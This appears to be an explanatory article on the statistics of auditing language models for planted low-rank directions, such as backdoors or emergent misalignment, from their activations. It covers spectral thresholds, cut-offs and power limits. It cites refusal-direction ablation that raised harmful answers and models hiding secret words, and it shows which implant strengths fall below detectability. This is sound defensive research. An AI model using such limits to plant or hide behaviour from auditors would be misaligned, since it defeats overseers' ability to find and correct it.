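# How many prompts does it take to detect a planted direction in a model's activations?

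## What does it mean to detect a planted direction?

Detecting a planted direction means deciding, from a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), whether someone has changed the model along one or a few directions to give it a hidden behaviour. The behaviour might be a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, or a general tendency to give harmful advice. An auditor runs the suspect model on a set of prompts, records the activations and looks for a pattern that a clean model would not produce. The number of prompts needed depends on the model's width, the strength of the change and what the auditor knows in advance. The mathematics comes from high-dimensional statistics, the study of data with roughly as many dimensions as observations, or more. Its theorems concern idealised random data, and few researchers have applied them to language models.

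A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called an activation. The hidden dimension d is 4,096 in a typical model with seven billion parameters and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that misalignment researchers often use. A direction in this d-dimensional space is a unit vector v, meaning d numbers whose squares add up to one, and the dot product v·x gives the position of an activation x along it. A direction usually mixes thousands of coordinates, each by a little, so checking the coordinates one at a time does not find it.

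Most hidden behaviours in the research literature come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Anyone who has the model's weights (its learned parameters) can fine-tune it or edit the weights directly.

### Why a behaviour can fit in a few directions

The best-known case is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations of each of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful instructions and, separately, on 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v. When they erased the component along v from every activation, replacing x with x − (v·x)v, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. When they added the difference to activations on harmless requests, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga. The erasure can also be made permanent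 by editing the weights. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this edit raised the rate of harmful answers in Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. It had less effect on Llama-2 70B, where the rate after the edit was 4% with the default system prompt and 63% without it.

Later work complicates this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Pushing activations along any of the 11 still raised refusal in nearly the same way, but erasing the safety direction left much of the refusal in place for requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reviews other work that describes refusal as a cone of directions and separates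 recognising harm from refusing.

Emergent misalignment is the other much-studied case. After fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving risky financial advice, a model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) credits Turner and colleagues (2025) with producing the effect through a rank-one adapter, and Soligo and colleagues (2025) with showing that differently fine-tuned models converge on similar directions.

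An adapter keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds a small matrix to it. In a rank-one adapter, the added matrix is a column times a row, baᵀ, so an input y yields Wy + (a·y)b. The adapter computes one number, a·y, and adds that multiple of the fixed vector b. If the matrix writes into the activation, the activation at that layer changes only along b. Later layers are nonlinear and can spread the change over more directions. A low-rank implant is any change that acts along r directions, with r much smaller than d.

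Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter. Forty examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further bad training, but the researchers could misalign it again once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count rank-one adapters among the settings where emergent misalignment occurs, and describe its cause as contested.

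In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how many directions the behaviour needs, using the same Qwen model. Before any misaligned training, Nadaf compared activations on identical text framed as coming from a reckless or a cautious speaker, and extracted four directions per subject area. Erasing the resulting subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while erasing a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%. The erasure also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. Erasing the subspace after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment. Erasing a handful of directions out of 5,120 was therefore enough to stop the behaviour from forming, but a good part of its later expression may not depend on them.

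### The basic model

Take one activation per prompt, at a fixed layer and token position. The basic model of a planted direction is

xᵢ = μ + zᵢ + aᵢv

where xᵢ is the activation on prompt i, μ is the clean model's average activation, zᵢ is noise and aᵢ is the amount of the planted change on that prompt. "Noise" here means everything that moves activations for innocent reasons, such as topic, language and phrasing. The amount aᵢ is in units of the noise's standard deviation along v. If it is the same on every prompt, it is a constant shift, δ. If it varies around zero, its variance is the spike strength h. If the behaviour fires on a share ε of prompts, then aᵢ equals the firing shift s on those prompts and zero elsewhere.

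Constant shifts occur in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) measured the difference in activations between fine-tuned models and their originals at each of the first five tokens, averaged over 10,000 samples of unrelated text. Adding a scaled-up copy of such an average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. The basic model also assumes that v is the same on all prompts. This looks roughly right, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts.

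When the amount varies, it changes the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table whose entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix gives the variance of the data along any direction. An eigenvector of the matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the largest variance along any direction. *High dimensional PCA* (2020) describes principal component analysis (PCA) as finding these eigenvectors in order of decreasing variance.

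Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A clean model's activations then have covariance I, the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. The planted direction changes the covariance to I + hvvᵀ, which has one eigenvalue of 1 + h and the rest equal to 1. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model, a name that *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) traces to Johnstone (2001). With d = 4,096 and h = 1, the variance along v doubles, while the total variance goes from 4,096 to 4,097.

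### The audit as a hypothesis test

An audit must decide from data whether a model is clean (the null hypothesis) or carries an implant (the alternative). *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019) describes this choice for the spiked model, where the test must decide whether n independent samples come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance I or from one with an added spike. The test's false-positive rate is the chance that it flags a clean model, and its power is the chance that it flags an implanted one.

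Suppose the auditor knows v and the clean average, and the implant adds a constant shift of δ = 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. With Gaussian noise and n = 1,000 prompts, the average position along v has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or 0.032. If the auditor flags any model whose average exceeds the clean value by 0.052, the false-positive rate is 5% and the power is 94%. With 400 prompts and the same false-positive rate, power drops to 64%. The hidden dimension doesn't affect these results because the auditor measures only the position along v.

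The sample size n counts independent observations, which usually means prompts, so a thousand tokens from one long document count as far fewer than a thousand samples. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which sets up a different kind of model audit as a hypothesis test, treats repeated outputs from one test item as a single observation because counting them separately would inflate the sample size. Nadaf likewise uses the prompt as the unit.

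An auditor often has a reference model to compare against, normally the base model before fine-tuning. Every fine-tune changes the model, so a difference from the base model shows only that fine-tuning took place, as Gupta (2026) points out for weights in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*. To conclude more, the auditor has to know what harmless fine-tuning looks like and use that as the null hypothesis.

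An auditor who correctly detects a planted direction may still not know what it does. Statisticians distinguish detection, which means determining whether a planted direction exists, from recovery, which means estimating that direction, v. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry et al., 2018) counts recovery as successful when the estimate keeps some correlation with v as the dimension grows. This standard is modest but far above guessing, since the squared cosine between v and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions averages 1/4,096.

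Understanding the behaviour is a further task, and no theorem about spikes covers it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. Given the difference between base and fine-tuned activations on an innocuous prompt, an oracle could name the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. On models that hide a secret word, it found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An auditor could therefore have good evidence of an implant and still have little idea what it is for.

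### Four features that decide the difficulty

The most important factor is whether the auditor knows the planted direction v. An auditor who knows v can reduce the d activation values for each prompt to one number. Otherwise, the auditor has to search for v, and will also find directions that look planted but aren't.

How the amount varies across prompts determines which statistic can detect the direction. A constant amount shifts the average activation but leaves the covariance unchanged, so an auditor who doesn't know the clean average can't detect it. If the amount varies around zero, the variance along v increases and the average stays the same. A behaviour that fires only on rare prompts has little effect on either statistic, because the amount is usually zero.

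The remaining feature is how well the auditor knows the noise. An auditor who knows the clean covariance exactly can rescale the data so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, as in the calculations above. If the auditor has to guess the covariance, they may mistake an ordinary difference in topic for an implant.

### Why an unknown direction is hard to find

In two dimensions, each of 1,000 prompts is a dot on a sheet of paper, and pure noise makes a roughly round cloud. The auditor measures the variance of the dots along a line through the cloud at every angle. Because a random cloud is never perfectly round, the largest measured variance is about 1.04, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. A planted direction with h = 1 stretches the cloud into an obvious ellipse, and the auditor can read the direction from the ellipse's long axis.

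Suppose the 1,000 prompts are still pure noise, but d = 4,096 and the auditor measures variance along the direction of one prompt's activation vector. A noise vector in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about √4,096 = 64, so that prompt sits about 64 standard deviations from the centre along this direction. It adds about 64²/1,000 ≈ 4.1 to the measured variance, and the other 999 prompts together add about 1. The auditor therefore measures a variance of about 5.1 in this direction, even though the data has no structure.

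A search over all d dimensions finds even larger variances in pure noise. By a classical theorem on random matrices, the largest measured variance approaches (1 + √(d/n))² as n and d grow together. The right-hand column below comes from this formula, and the middle column comes from a direct calculation for two dimensions.

| Prompts n | Largest variance in pure noise, d = 2 | Largest variance in pure noise, d = 4,096 |
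|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 prompts, a planted direction with a true variance of 2 does not stand out, because noise alone produces a direction with a measured variance of 9.1. An auditor who already knew the planted direction v could easily detect it. In a clean model, the measured variance along a fixed direction has a true value of 1 and a standard error of only 0.045, so a variance of 2 is 22 standard errors too high.

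Noise can also look like structure in ways other than variance. If we randomly label the 1,000 noise vectors "suspicious" or "ordinary", some direction will separate the labels perfectly, because there are fewer prompts than dimensions. Along that direction, every suspicious prompt lies at about +1.76 standard deviations and every ordinary one at about −1.76 (the magnitude is √((d − n)/n) for n prompts in d dimensions). A histogram would show two spikes with nothing in between.

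Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, proved the general result for Gaussian noise. If n grows much faster than d, the data look Gaussian along every direction. If d grows much faster than n, then for any distribution there is some direction along which the data match it. When n and d stay in proportion, the data can match some shapes but not others. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, characterised exactly which shapes a broad class of search algorithms, including gradient-based ones, can find in pure noise at a fixed ratio of n to d. If such an algorithm found a shape outside that set, it would suggest that the data contain real structure.

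An auditor can reduce false alarms by searching for a direction on one set of prompts and measuring its variance on a fresh set, where the variance falls to about 1 if it was high only by chance. But this can find the implant only if the search turns up a direction partly aligned with v. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the overlap between v and the direction of largest variance tends to zero unless h exceeds √(d/n), which is about 2 for 1,000 prompts and d = 4,096.

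## When does a planted direction stand out from the noise?

The usual way to look for an unknown planted direction is to find the direction along which the activations vary most, then check whether noise alone could have produced that much variance. Statisticians call this a spectral test, because it relies on the eigenvalues (the spectrum) of a covariance matrix. The auditor proceeds in four steps:

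1. Run the suspect model on n prompts and record one activation per prompt.
2. Subtract the average activation and rescale the data so that a clean model's noise would have variance 1 in every direction.
3. Form the sample covariance matrix S = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which estimates the true covariance from the n rescaled activations xᵢ.
4. Compute the largest eigenvalue of S and flag the model if it exceeds a cut-off that clean models rarely reach.

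With fewer prompts than dimensions, the auditor doesn't need to compute the d-by-d matrix. As Ma (2008) notes in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue*, the n-by-n table of dot products between the activations has the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a factor of n. For 500 prompts, a laptop can compute them in well under a second. The second step is harder because the auditor has to estimate the noise, which is very uneven across directions in real activations. The theorems below assume that this step has worked.

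### How noise alone spreads the eigenvalues

Even in a clean model, where every true eigenvalue is 1, the eigenvalues of S can be far from 1. With n = 500 prompts and d = 4,096 dimensions, S is a sum of 500 terms, one per prompt, so it has at most 500 non-zero eigenvalues. These still add up to the total variance, which is about 4,096, so they average about 4,096/500 ≈ 8.2. The sample has no variance in the remaining 3,596 dimensions.

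If the 500 activations all had the same length and were at exact right angles to each other, each non-zero eigenvalue would be 8.2. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions come close to this, with a typical cosine of 1/64 between any two. But there are about 125,000 pairs, and the small overlaps add up. Some directions overlap slightly with many activations at once, and the variance along them is well above 8.2, while along others it is well below.

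Marchenko and Pastur worked out the exact spread in 1967. Write c for the ratio d/n. As d and n grow together with c fixed, the non-zero eigenvalues fill a band from a = (1 − √c)² to b = (1 + √c)². The upper edge b is the limit given earlier for the largest variance in pure noise. Within the band, the density is

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcx)

When d is larger than n, this density covers only the non-zero eigenvalues, which make up a fraction 1/c of the total. In the example, c is 8.19 and the band runs from 3.5 to 14.9. The review *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) calls this effect eigenvalue spreading. Its size depends only on c, so an auditor who moves to a model twice as wide needs twice as many prompts to get the same band.

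### The threshold

A planted direction of strength h raises one true eigenvalue from 1 to 1 + h. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the effect on the sample is all or nothing in the limit of large d and n. If h is at most √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue of S converges to the upper edge of the noise band, exactly as it would in a clean model. If h is larger, one eigenvalue leaves the band and converges to

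(1 + h)(1 + c/h)

Solving h > √(d/n) for the number of prompts gives n > d/h². The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the model's width, d, and quadruples when the signal strength, h, is halved.

Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives the threshold with linear algebra. Choose coordinates so that v is the first axis. The top-left entry of S is then the sample variance along v, which is about 1 + h. The block of S that leaves out the first row and column is pure noise, and its eigenvalues λⱼ fill the band. The rest of the first row contains the sample covariances bⱼ between the position along v and the position along each eigenvector of the noise. Their true values are zero, but in a finite sample each is off by chance, with variance (1 + h)λⱼ/n. Any eigenvalue λ of the whole matrix has to satisfy

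λ = (1 + h) + Σⱼ bⱼ²/(λ − λⱼ)

The first term is the variance along v, and the sum is the contribution from chance correlations with the noise. The sum is largest at the band's upper edge, where it equals (1 + h)√c, and shrinks as λ rises above that edge. An eigenvalue can therefore lie above the band only if (1 + h)(1 + √c) > (1 + √c)², which simplifies to h > √c.

With 500 prompts and d = 4,096, the threshold √c is 2.86. A planted direction v with h = 4 has a variance of 5, and chance correlations add 10.2, so the eigenvalue is 15.2, just above the noise band's upper edge at 14.9. Two thirds of that eigenvalue is noise, and the variance along v itself is lower than the variance along most noise eigenvectors in the same sample. With h = 2, the variance is 3 and chance correlations could add at most 8.6, so the total stays inside the band.

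The theorem of Baik and colleagues covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. Activations are real, and an audit often has fewer prompts than dimensions. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) gives a theorem that fits this case. It holds for real data at any ratio of d to n, and the noise need not be Gaussian, provided the data are a linear mixture of independent, identically distributed variables with a finite fourth moment.

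The theorem also covers several planted directions, as long as their number stays fixed while d and n grow. Each direction must exceed the threshold by itself. At d = 4,096, detecting a single direction with h = 4 takes more than 256 prompts, while detecting four directions, each with h = 1, takes more than 4,096, even though the total extra variance is the same.

Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013) showed in *Asymptotic Power of Sphericity Tests for High-Dimensional Data* that, below the threshold, tests based on the largest eigenvalue flag models with a planted direction no more often than clean ones. Tests that use all the eigenvalues do somewhat better.

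The table gives the band and the threshold for d = 4,096. The last column gives the strength at which the top eigenvector of S reaches a squared overlap of 0.5 with v. All the numbers come from the limiting formulas, not from measurements on a language model.

| Prompts n | Noise band | Threshold h | h for squared overlap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.8 to 101.0 | 9.1 | 83.9 |
| 500 | 3.5 to 14.9 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
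| 4,096 | 0 to 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 40,960 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 409,600 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With 50 prompts, this test can detect an implant only if it multiplies the variance along v by at least ten. To detect one that raises the variance by only 10%, the auditor needs more than 400,000 prompts.

### Two ways of writing the threshold

Papers define signal strength differently, so anyone who takes a threshold from one needs to check which definition it uses. Onatski and colleagues use the extra variance h, as does *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, which makes the threshold √(d/n). Baik and Silverstein use the total variance along v, 1 + h, as do Johnstone and Paul, which makes it 1 + √(d/n). For 500 prompts and d = 4,096, the same threshold is therefore 2.86 in some papers and 3.86 in others.

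An implant that doubles the variance along v has h = 1 and needs 4,096 prompts. An auditor who mistakenly used the total variance along v, which is 2, for h in d/h² would conclude that 1,024 are enough. Notation also varies between papers. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* uses n for the dimension and γ for the number of dimensions per sample, while Baik and colleagues use γ² for the number of samples per dimension.

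### How well the auditor recovers the direction

Once an eigenvalue has left the band, its eigenvector u is the natural estimate of v. In the same large-sample limit, the squared overlap between them is

(u·v)² = (1 − c/h²)/(1 + c/h)

The squared cosine of the angle between u and v is zero at the threshold and rises gradually above it. At n = 500 and h = 4, it is only 0.16, which puts u at an angle of 66° to v. The other 84% of u's squared length is noise. Johnstone and Paul explain that, for Gaussian data, this noise points in a uniformly random direction at right angles to v, so the auditor can't tell from u alone which part to trust. They call the effect eigenvector inconsistency and suspect it is the least recognised of the high-dimensional effects they review.

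Setting the overlap to 0.5 and solving for n gives n = (h + 2)d/h², which is h + 2 times the number of prompts at the detection threshold. For h = 4 and d = 4,096, detection becomes possible above 256 prompts, but an overlap of 0.5 requires 1,536 and an overlap of 0.9 requires about 11,800. The gap between detecting the direction and estimating it well is widest when there are few prompts. With 50 prompts, even an implant at nine times the threshold strength would give the auditor a direction with an overlap of only about 0.5.

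The error in u matters a great deal if the auditor wants to remove the behaviour, because erasing a direction whose squared overlap with v is 0.16 leaves 84% of v's squared length in the activations. A poor estimate can still be enough to confirm that there is an implant. On fresh prompts, the variance along u is 1 + h(u·v)², or 1.64 in this example. With 500 fresh prompts, that is about ten standard errors above the clean value of 1.

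A wider model also makes the planted direction harder to detect. If the spike keeps the same strength while d grows, the estimate can only get worse, as *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) notes in summarising these results. With 500 prompts, the threshold at width 8,192 is 4.05. An implant with h = 4, which was detectable at width 4,096, now falls just below it, and the overlap tends to zero.

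### Setting the cut-off

The edge of the band is a limit, so in a finite sample the largest noise eigenvalue falls slightly above or below it. The auditor needs to know how much it varies to set the false-positive rate. The Tracy–Widom law, a bell-like distribution with a longer right tail, describes this variation for many kinds of large random matrix. Johnstone proved in 2001 that, for real Gaussian noise, the largest eigenvalue of S follows this law once centred and scaled.

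Ma proved that slightly adjusted constants make the approximation more accurate. Let A = √(n − ½) and B = √(d − ½). The centre and the scale are

μ = (A + B)²/n and σ = (A + B)(1/A + 1/B)^(1/3)/n

The cut-off is μ + 0.98σ for a 5% false-positive rate and μ + 2.02σ for 1%. An auditor who has subtracted the sample average should replace n with n − 1 in A, though this makes almost no difference at n = 500. *Distribution of the largest eigenvalue for real Wishart and Gaussian random matrices* (2012) gives a shifted gamma distribution as a simple substitute for the Tracy–Widom tables, and exact formulas for finite n and d.

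With n = 500 and d = 4,096, μ is 14.91 and σ is 0.068, so the cut-offs are 14.98 at the 5% level and 15.05 at the 1% level. In a clean model, the largest eigenvalue averages about 14.83, with a standard deviation of 0.09. An implant with h = 4 raises that average to 15.24. The variance formula in Johnstone and Paul gives a standard deviation of 0.22 for this case, so the test at the 5% level detects the implant roughly 88% of the time.

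These margins are small, so a precise cut-off is reliable only if the auditor knows the noise variance accurately. If the auditor underestimates it by 2%, every eigenvalue comes out 2% too high, the clean average rises from 14.83 to about 15.13, and the test flags nearly every clean model.

### What changes in small samples

Everything above the cut-off formulas describes the limit of large d and n, and an audit with 50 or 500 prompts is some way from that limit. The false-positive rate still stays close to its nominal value at small sizes. Ma simulated 40,000 clean datasets at each of several sizes. With five samples in five dimensions, 95.4% fell below the nominal 95% point, and with 100 samples in 100 dimensions, 95.1% did.

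The threshold marks where detection becomes possible in the limit, and a test will often miss an implant slightly above it. By the same formulas as before, a test at the 5% level with 500 prompts reaches 90% power at h ≈ 4.1, about 1.4 times the threshold. With 50 prompts, the same power requires h ≈ 19, about twice the threshold. The second figure is rough because it treats the eigenvalue as Gaussian, which is less accurate with so few prompts.

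Baik and Silverstein ran a simulation that resembles an audit, with 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions and planted directions of strength h = 2 and h = 3. The threshold is h = 1.41, and the formula predicts eigenvalues of 6.00 and 6.67. One Gaussian dataset gave 5.85 and 6.40, and one made from random ±1 values gave 6.01 and 6.73. The formula is off by a few per cent at most, but this close to the edge, an error that small can decide whether a direction is detected. The 5.85 is just under the 5% cut-off for this n and d (5.855, using Ma's constants), so the test would miss a planted direction 40% stronger than the threshold.

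Nadler shows that there is no sharp transition in finite samples. The eigenvalue from the planted direction and the largest eigenvalue from noise can swap places, and the top eigenvector then jumps from an estimate of v to a random direction. In one of Nadler's simulations, with d = 600 and h = 4, the threshold is 38 samples. The overlap rose as the sample grew, collapsed at 77 samples, about twice the threshold, and recovered to around 0.5 shortly afterwards. An auditor who stopped at 77 samples would have reported a direction unrelated to the implant.

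Nadler therefore warns that if the bootstrap is used to estimate uncertainty by resampling the same data, the top eigenvector will be pure noise in some resamples when the signal is weak. Direct simulation is a better check on the test's power and takes little compute. The auditor draws n Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, adds a planted direction of strength h, records the largest eigenvalue, and repeats this a few thousand times. The share of runs in which that eigenvalue exceeds the cut-off is the estimated power at that n, d and h, and the estimate doesn't rely on a limit theorem. Because the simulated noise is ideal, the result is an upper estimate of the test's power on a model whose noise the auditor knows less well.

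## Can a better test find what the largest eigenvalue misses?

Below the threshold h = √(d/n), the largest eigenvalue does not reveal whether a model has a planted direction. An auditor could instead use all the eigenvalues, or train a classifier on the raw activations. Statisticians have addressed every alternative at once by studying the best possible test. They proved that if the auditor knows nothing about the direction v, no test is reliable below the threshold, although some do better than guessing. Knowledge about v, or noise that isn't Gaussian, can change this result.

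### The best possible test

The likelihood ratio L is the probability density of the observed activations if the model has an implant, divided by their density if the model is clean. Flagging models with a high L gives the most power possible at any given false-positive rate, so if this test fails, every other test fails too. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Precise Error Rates for Computationally Efficient Testing* (Moitra and Wein, 2023) takes as its starting point.

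For an auditor who knows v, the ratio is

L_v = (1 + h)^(−n/2) · exp( h/(2(1 + h)) · Σ (v·xᵢ)² )

which depends on the data only through the variance along v. With h = 1 and 1,000 prompts, L_v is typically around e¹⁵³ for an implanted model and e⁻⁹⁷ for a clean one, so the auditor can hardly go wrong.

An auditor who doesn't know v has to average L_v over all directions. In 4,096 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to v, so the directions close to v, where the ratio is huge, get almost no weight. With the same h and the same 1,000 prompts, the limiting formulas of Onatski and colleagues give an averaged ratio of about 1.07 for a typical implanted model and 0.93 for a typical clean one. This difference is smaller than the chance variation between datasets.

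### Why no test is reliable below the threshold

The usual proof looks at the second moment of L, which is the mean of L² over datasets from a clean model. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* gives the calculation:

1. L is an average over directions, so L² is an average over pairs of independent random directions v and v′.
2. For one such pair, the mean of L_v·L_v′ over clean datasets is (1 − h²⟨v,v′⟩²)^(−n/2), where ⟨v,v′⟩ is the dot product of the two directions.
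3. If v and v′ are uniform on the sphere, their dot product is close to g/√d, where g is a standard Gaussian variable. The expression in step 2 is then close to exp(nh²g²/2d).
4. The mean of this over g is (1 − nh²/d)^(−1/2) if nh²/d is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

The condition nh²/d < 1 is the same as h < √(d/n), so this calculation gives the same threshold as the largest eigenvalue without using eigenvalues. Pairs of directions with a large overlap each contribute a lot to the second moment, but below the threshold they are so rare that their total contribution stays small.

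If the second moment stays bounded as n and d grow, no test can have both error rates tend to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a test's power is at most the square root of the product of its false-positive rate and the second moment. So if the false-positive rate goes to zero, the power does too. Statisticians call this contiguity, meaning that if an event's probability goes to zero in clean models, it also goes to zero in implanted ones.

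A sharper inequality in the same paper bounds the power at a fixed false-positive rate. At half the threshold, the second moment is 1.15, and no test with a 5% false-positive rate can have more than 14% power.

The calculation needs a repair when h is 1 or more, which is the important case for an audit with fewer prompts than dimensions. With 500 prompts, for example, an implant with h = 2 is well below the threshold of 2.86, but the expression in step 2 is infinite whenever v and v′ overlap by ½ or more, which makes the second moment infinite. *Finite Size Corrections and Likelihood Ratio Fluctuations in the Spiked Wigner Model* (2017) attributes this kind of failure to rare events in which the likelihood ratio becomes exponentially large. Here, those events are datasets with an enormous variance along some direction.

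*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* counts only datasets whose variance along v is very close to 1 + h, which includes nearly all datasets from an implanted model. The truncated second moment stays bounded up to the threshold, so the conclusion also holds for large h.

### How much power remains

Contiguity rules out a test that is almost always right, but a test can still beat guessing. The simplest such test uses the total variance of the activations. At d = 4,096 with 1,024 prompts, an implant of strength h = 1 is at half the threshold and adds only 1 to an expected total of 4,096. The total has a standard deviation of about 2.8 across samples, so the implant shifts it by 0.35 standard deviations. Flagging high totals at a 5% false-positive rate detects the implant 10% of the time. This works only if the auditor knows the noise variance to well within 0.02%, because an error of that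 size would have the same effect as the implant.

Onatski and colleagues worked out the most power that any test based on the eigenvalues can achieve, which they call the power envelope. Write q for the signal strength as a fraction of the threshold, so that q² = nh²/d. If the auditor doesn't know the overall noise level, the highest power at false-positive rate α is

1 − Φ[ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − √( −½(ln(1 − q²) + q²) ) ]

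where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. If the auditor does know the noise level, the second q² drops out. Restricting the test to eigenvalues costs nothing here, because an auditor with no information about v has no reason to treat one direction differently from another. A test that does better for some directions has to do worse for others.

The table applies these formulas at a 5% false-positive rate. Like the formulas, the percentages are limits for large n and d, not measurements on language models. The largest-eigenvalue test would score 5% in every row.

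| Fraction of threshold | Prompts (h = 1, d = 4,096) | John's test | Best test, noise level unknown | Best test, noise level known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2,621 | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 3,697 | 12% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 4,014 | 12% | 33% | 40% |

The best test gets its power from tiny shifts in many eigenvalues. It computes the sum of ln(z − λⱼ) over all eigenvalues λⱼ of the sample covariance matrix S, where z = (1 + h)(1 + d/(nh)). The planted direction's eigenvalue would appear at z if the direction were above the threshold. No eigenvalue appears there when the direction is below the threshold, but the distances from z to the eigenvalues still contain a little evidence of it.

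This shortcut fails if the largest eigenvalue exceeds z. Onatski and colleagues therefore recommend computing the exact likelihood ratio and finding the cut-off by simulation. The auditor doesn't need to know h, because a version of the test that tries a range of values for h comes close to the envelope.

John's test, from 1971, is much easier to run. The auditor divides S by its average eigenvalue and computes U, the mean squared distance of the resulting eigenvalues from 1. At the 5% level, the test flags the model if ½(nU − d − 1) exceeds 1.645. It is nearly optimal for very weak signals, but its power never exceeds 13% for signals below the threshold. Like the other tests that use all the eigenvalues, it also reacts to uneven noise, which is a serious problem with real activations.

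In *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, El Alaoui and Jordan (2018) derived the smallest possible sum of the two error rates in a related model with known noise. Their theorem holds up to the threshold when every coordinate of v is ±1/√d and the planted amount is ±√h on each prompt. The minimum is 85% at half the threshold and 59% at 0.95 of it, compared with 100% for guessing. Since the planted amount here takes only two values, the limit doesn't depend on that amount being Gaussian.

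### Unreliable, not impossible

Power rises towards 100% as the signal approaches the threshold from below, so Onatski and colleagues call some earlier papers' description of detection below the threshold as impossible "overly pessimistic". But with an unknown noise level, their formula gives 50% power only at 99.9% of the threshold, and 90% power only within one part in 100 million of it. A limiting formula can't describe a real audit that precisely. In a finite sample the transition is gradual, so even the largest-eigenvalue test has some power just below the threshold.

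Detection below the threshold is better described as unreliable. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2016) say in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* that no test can reliably detect the planted direction there, but some tests do better than random guessing.

Suppose one model in 100 has an implant at 95% of the threshold. A flag from the best test, which has 21% power and a 5% false positive rate, raises the probability of an implant from 1% to only about 4%. The same test would be more useful on a large collection of models. If a supplier had put such an implant in all of its 200 models, an auditor would expect about 42 flags, compared with 10 if they were all clean. For a single model, the practical solution is to collect more prompts.

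An implant is also easier to detect when it acts along several directions, because the weak evidence from each adds up. For r directions of equal strength, the second-moment argument involves r² overlaps instead of one, which multiplies the square root in the power formula by r. With an unknown noise level, the best test would have 54% power against four directions, each at 80% of the threshold, compared with 11% against a single direction at that strength. These figures are calculated by extending the one-direction formula. *Detection of weak signals in high-dimensional complex-valued data* (2012) proves a theorem of this kind for complex-valued data and finds that signals well below the threshold can be detected with high probability.

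### Does it help to know something about the direction?

So far, v has been equally likely to point in any direction. An auditor may know more, for example that all of v's coordinates have the same size. Statisticians express such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over directions. Unlike a test based only on the eigenvalues, the likelihood-ratio test can use this prior.

For many priors, the extra knowledge doesn't change the threshold. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* considers directions whose coordinates are all ±1/√d, so that only the signs are unknown. This leaves 2^d possible directions instead of a continuum, yet no test can reliably detect a positive spike (an increase in variance) below the usual threshold. The main exception is a sparse direction, where most coordinates are zero.

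The same paper proves that, for a wide class of priors with independent coordinates, the spectral threshold is optimal whenever h is large enough. The threshold is √(d/n), so it is large when there are few prompts relative to the model's width. This kind of knowledge is therefore least likely to help in a small audit, although the theorem doesn't give a general figure for how large h must be.

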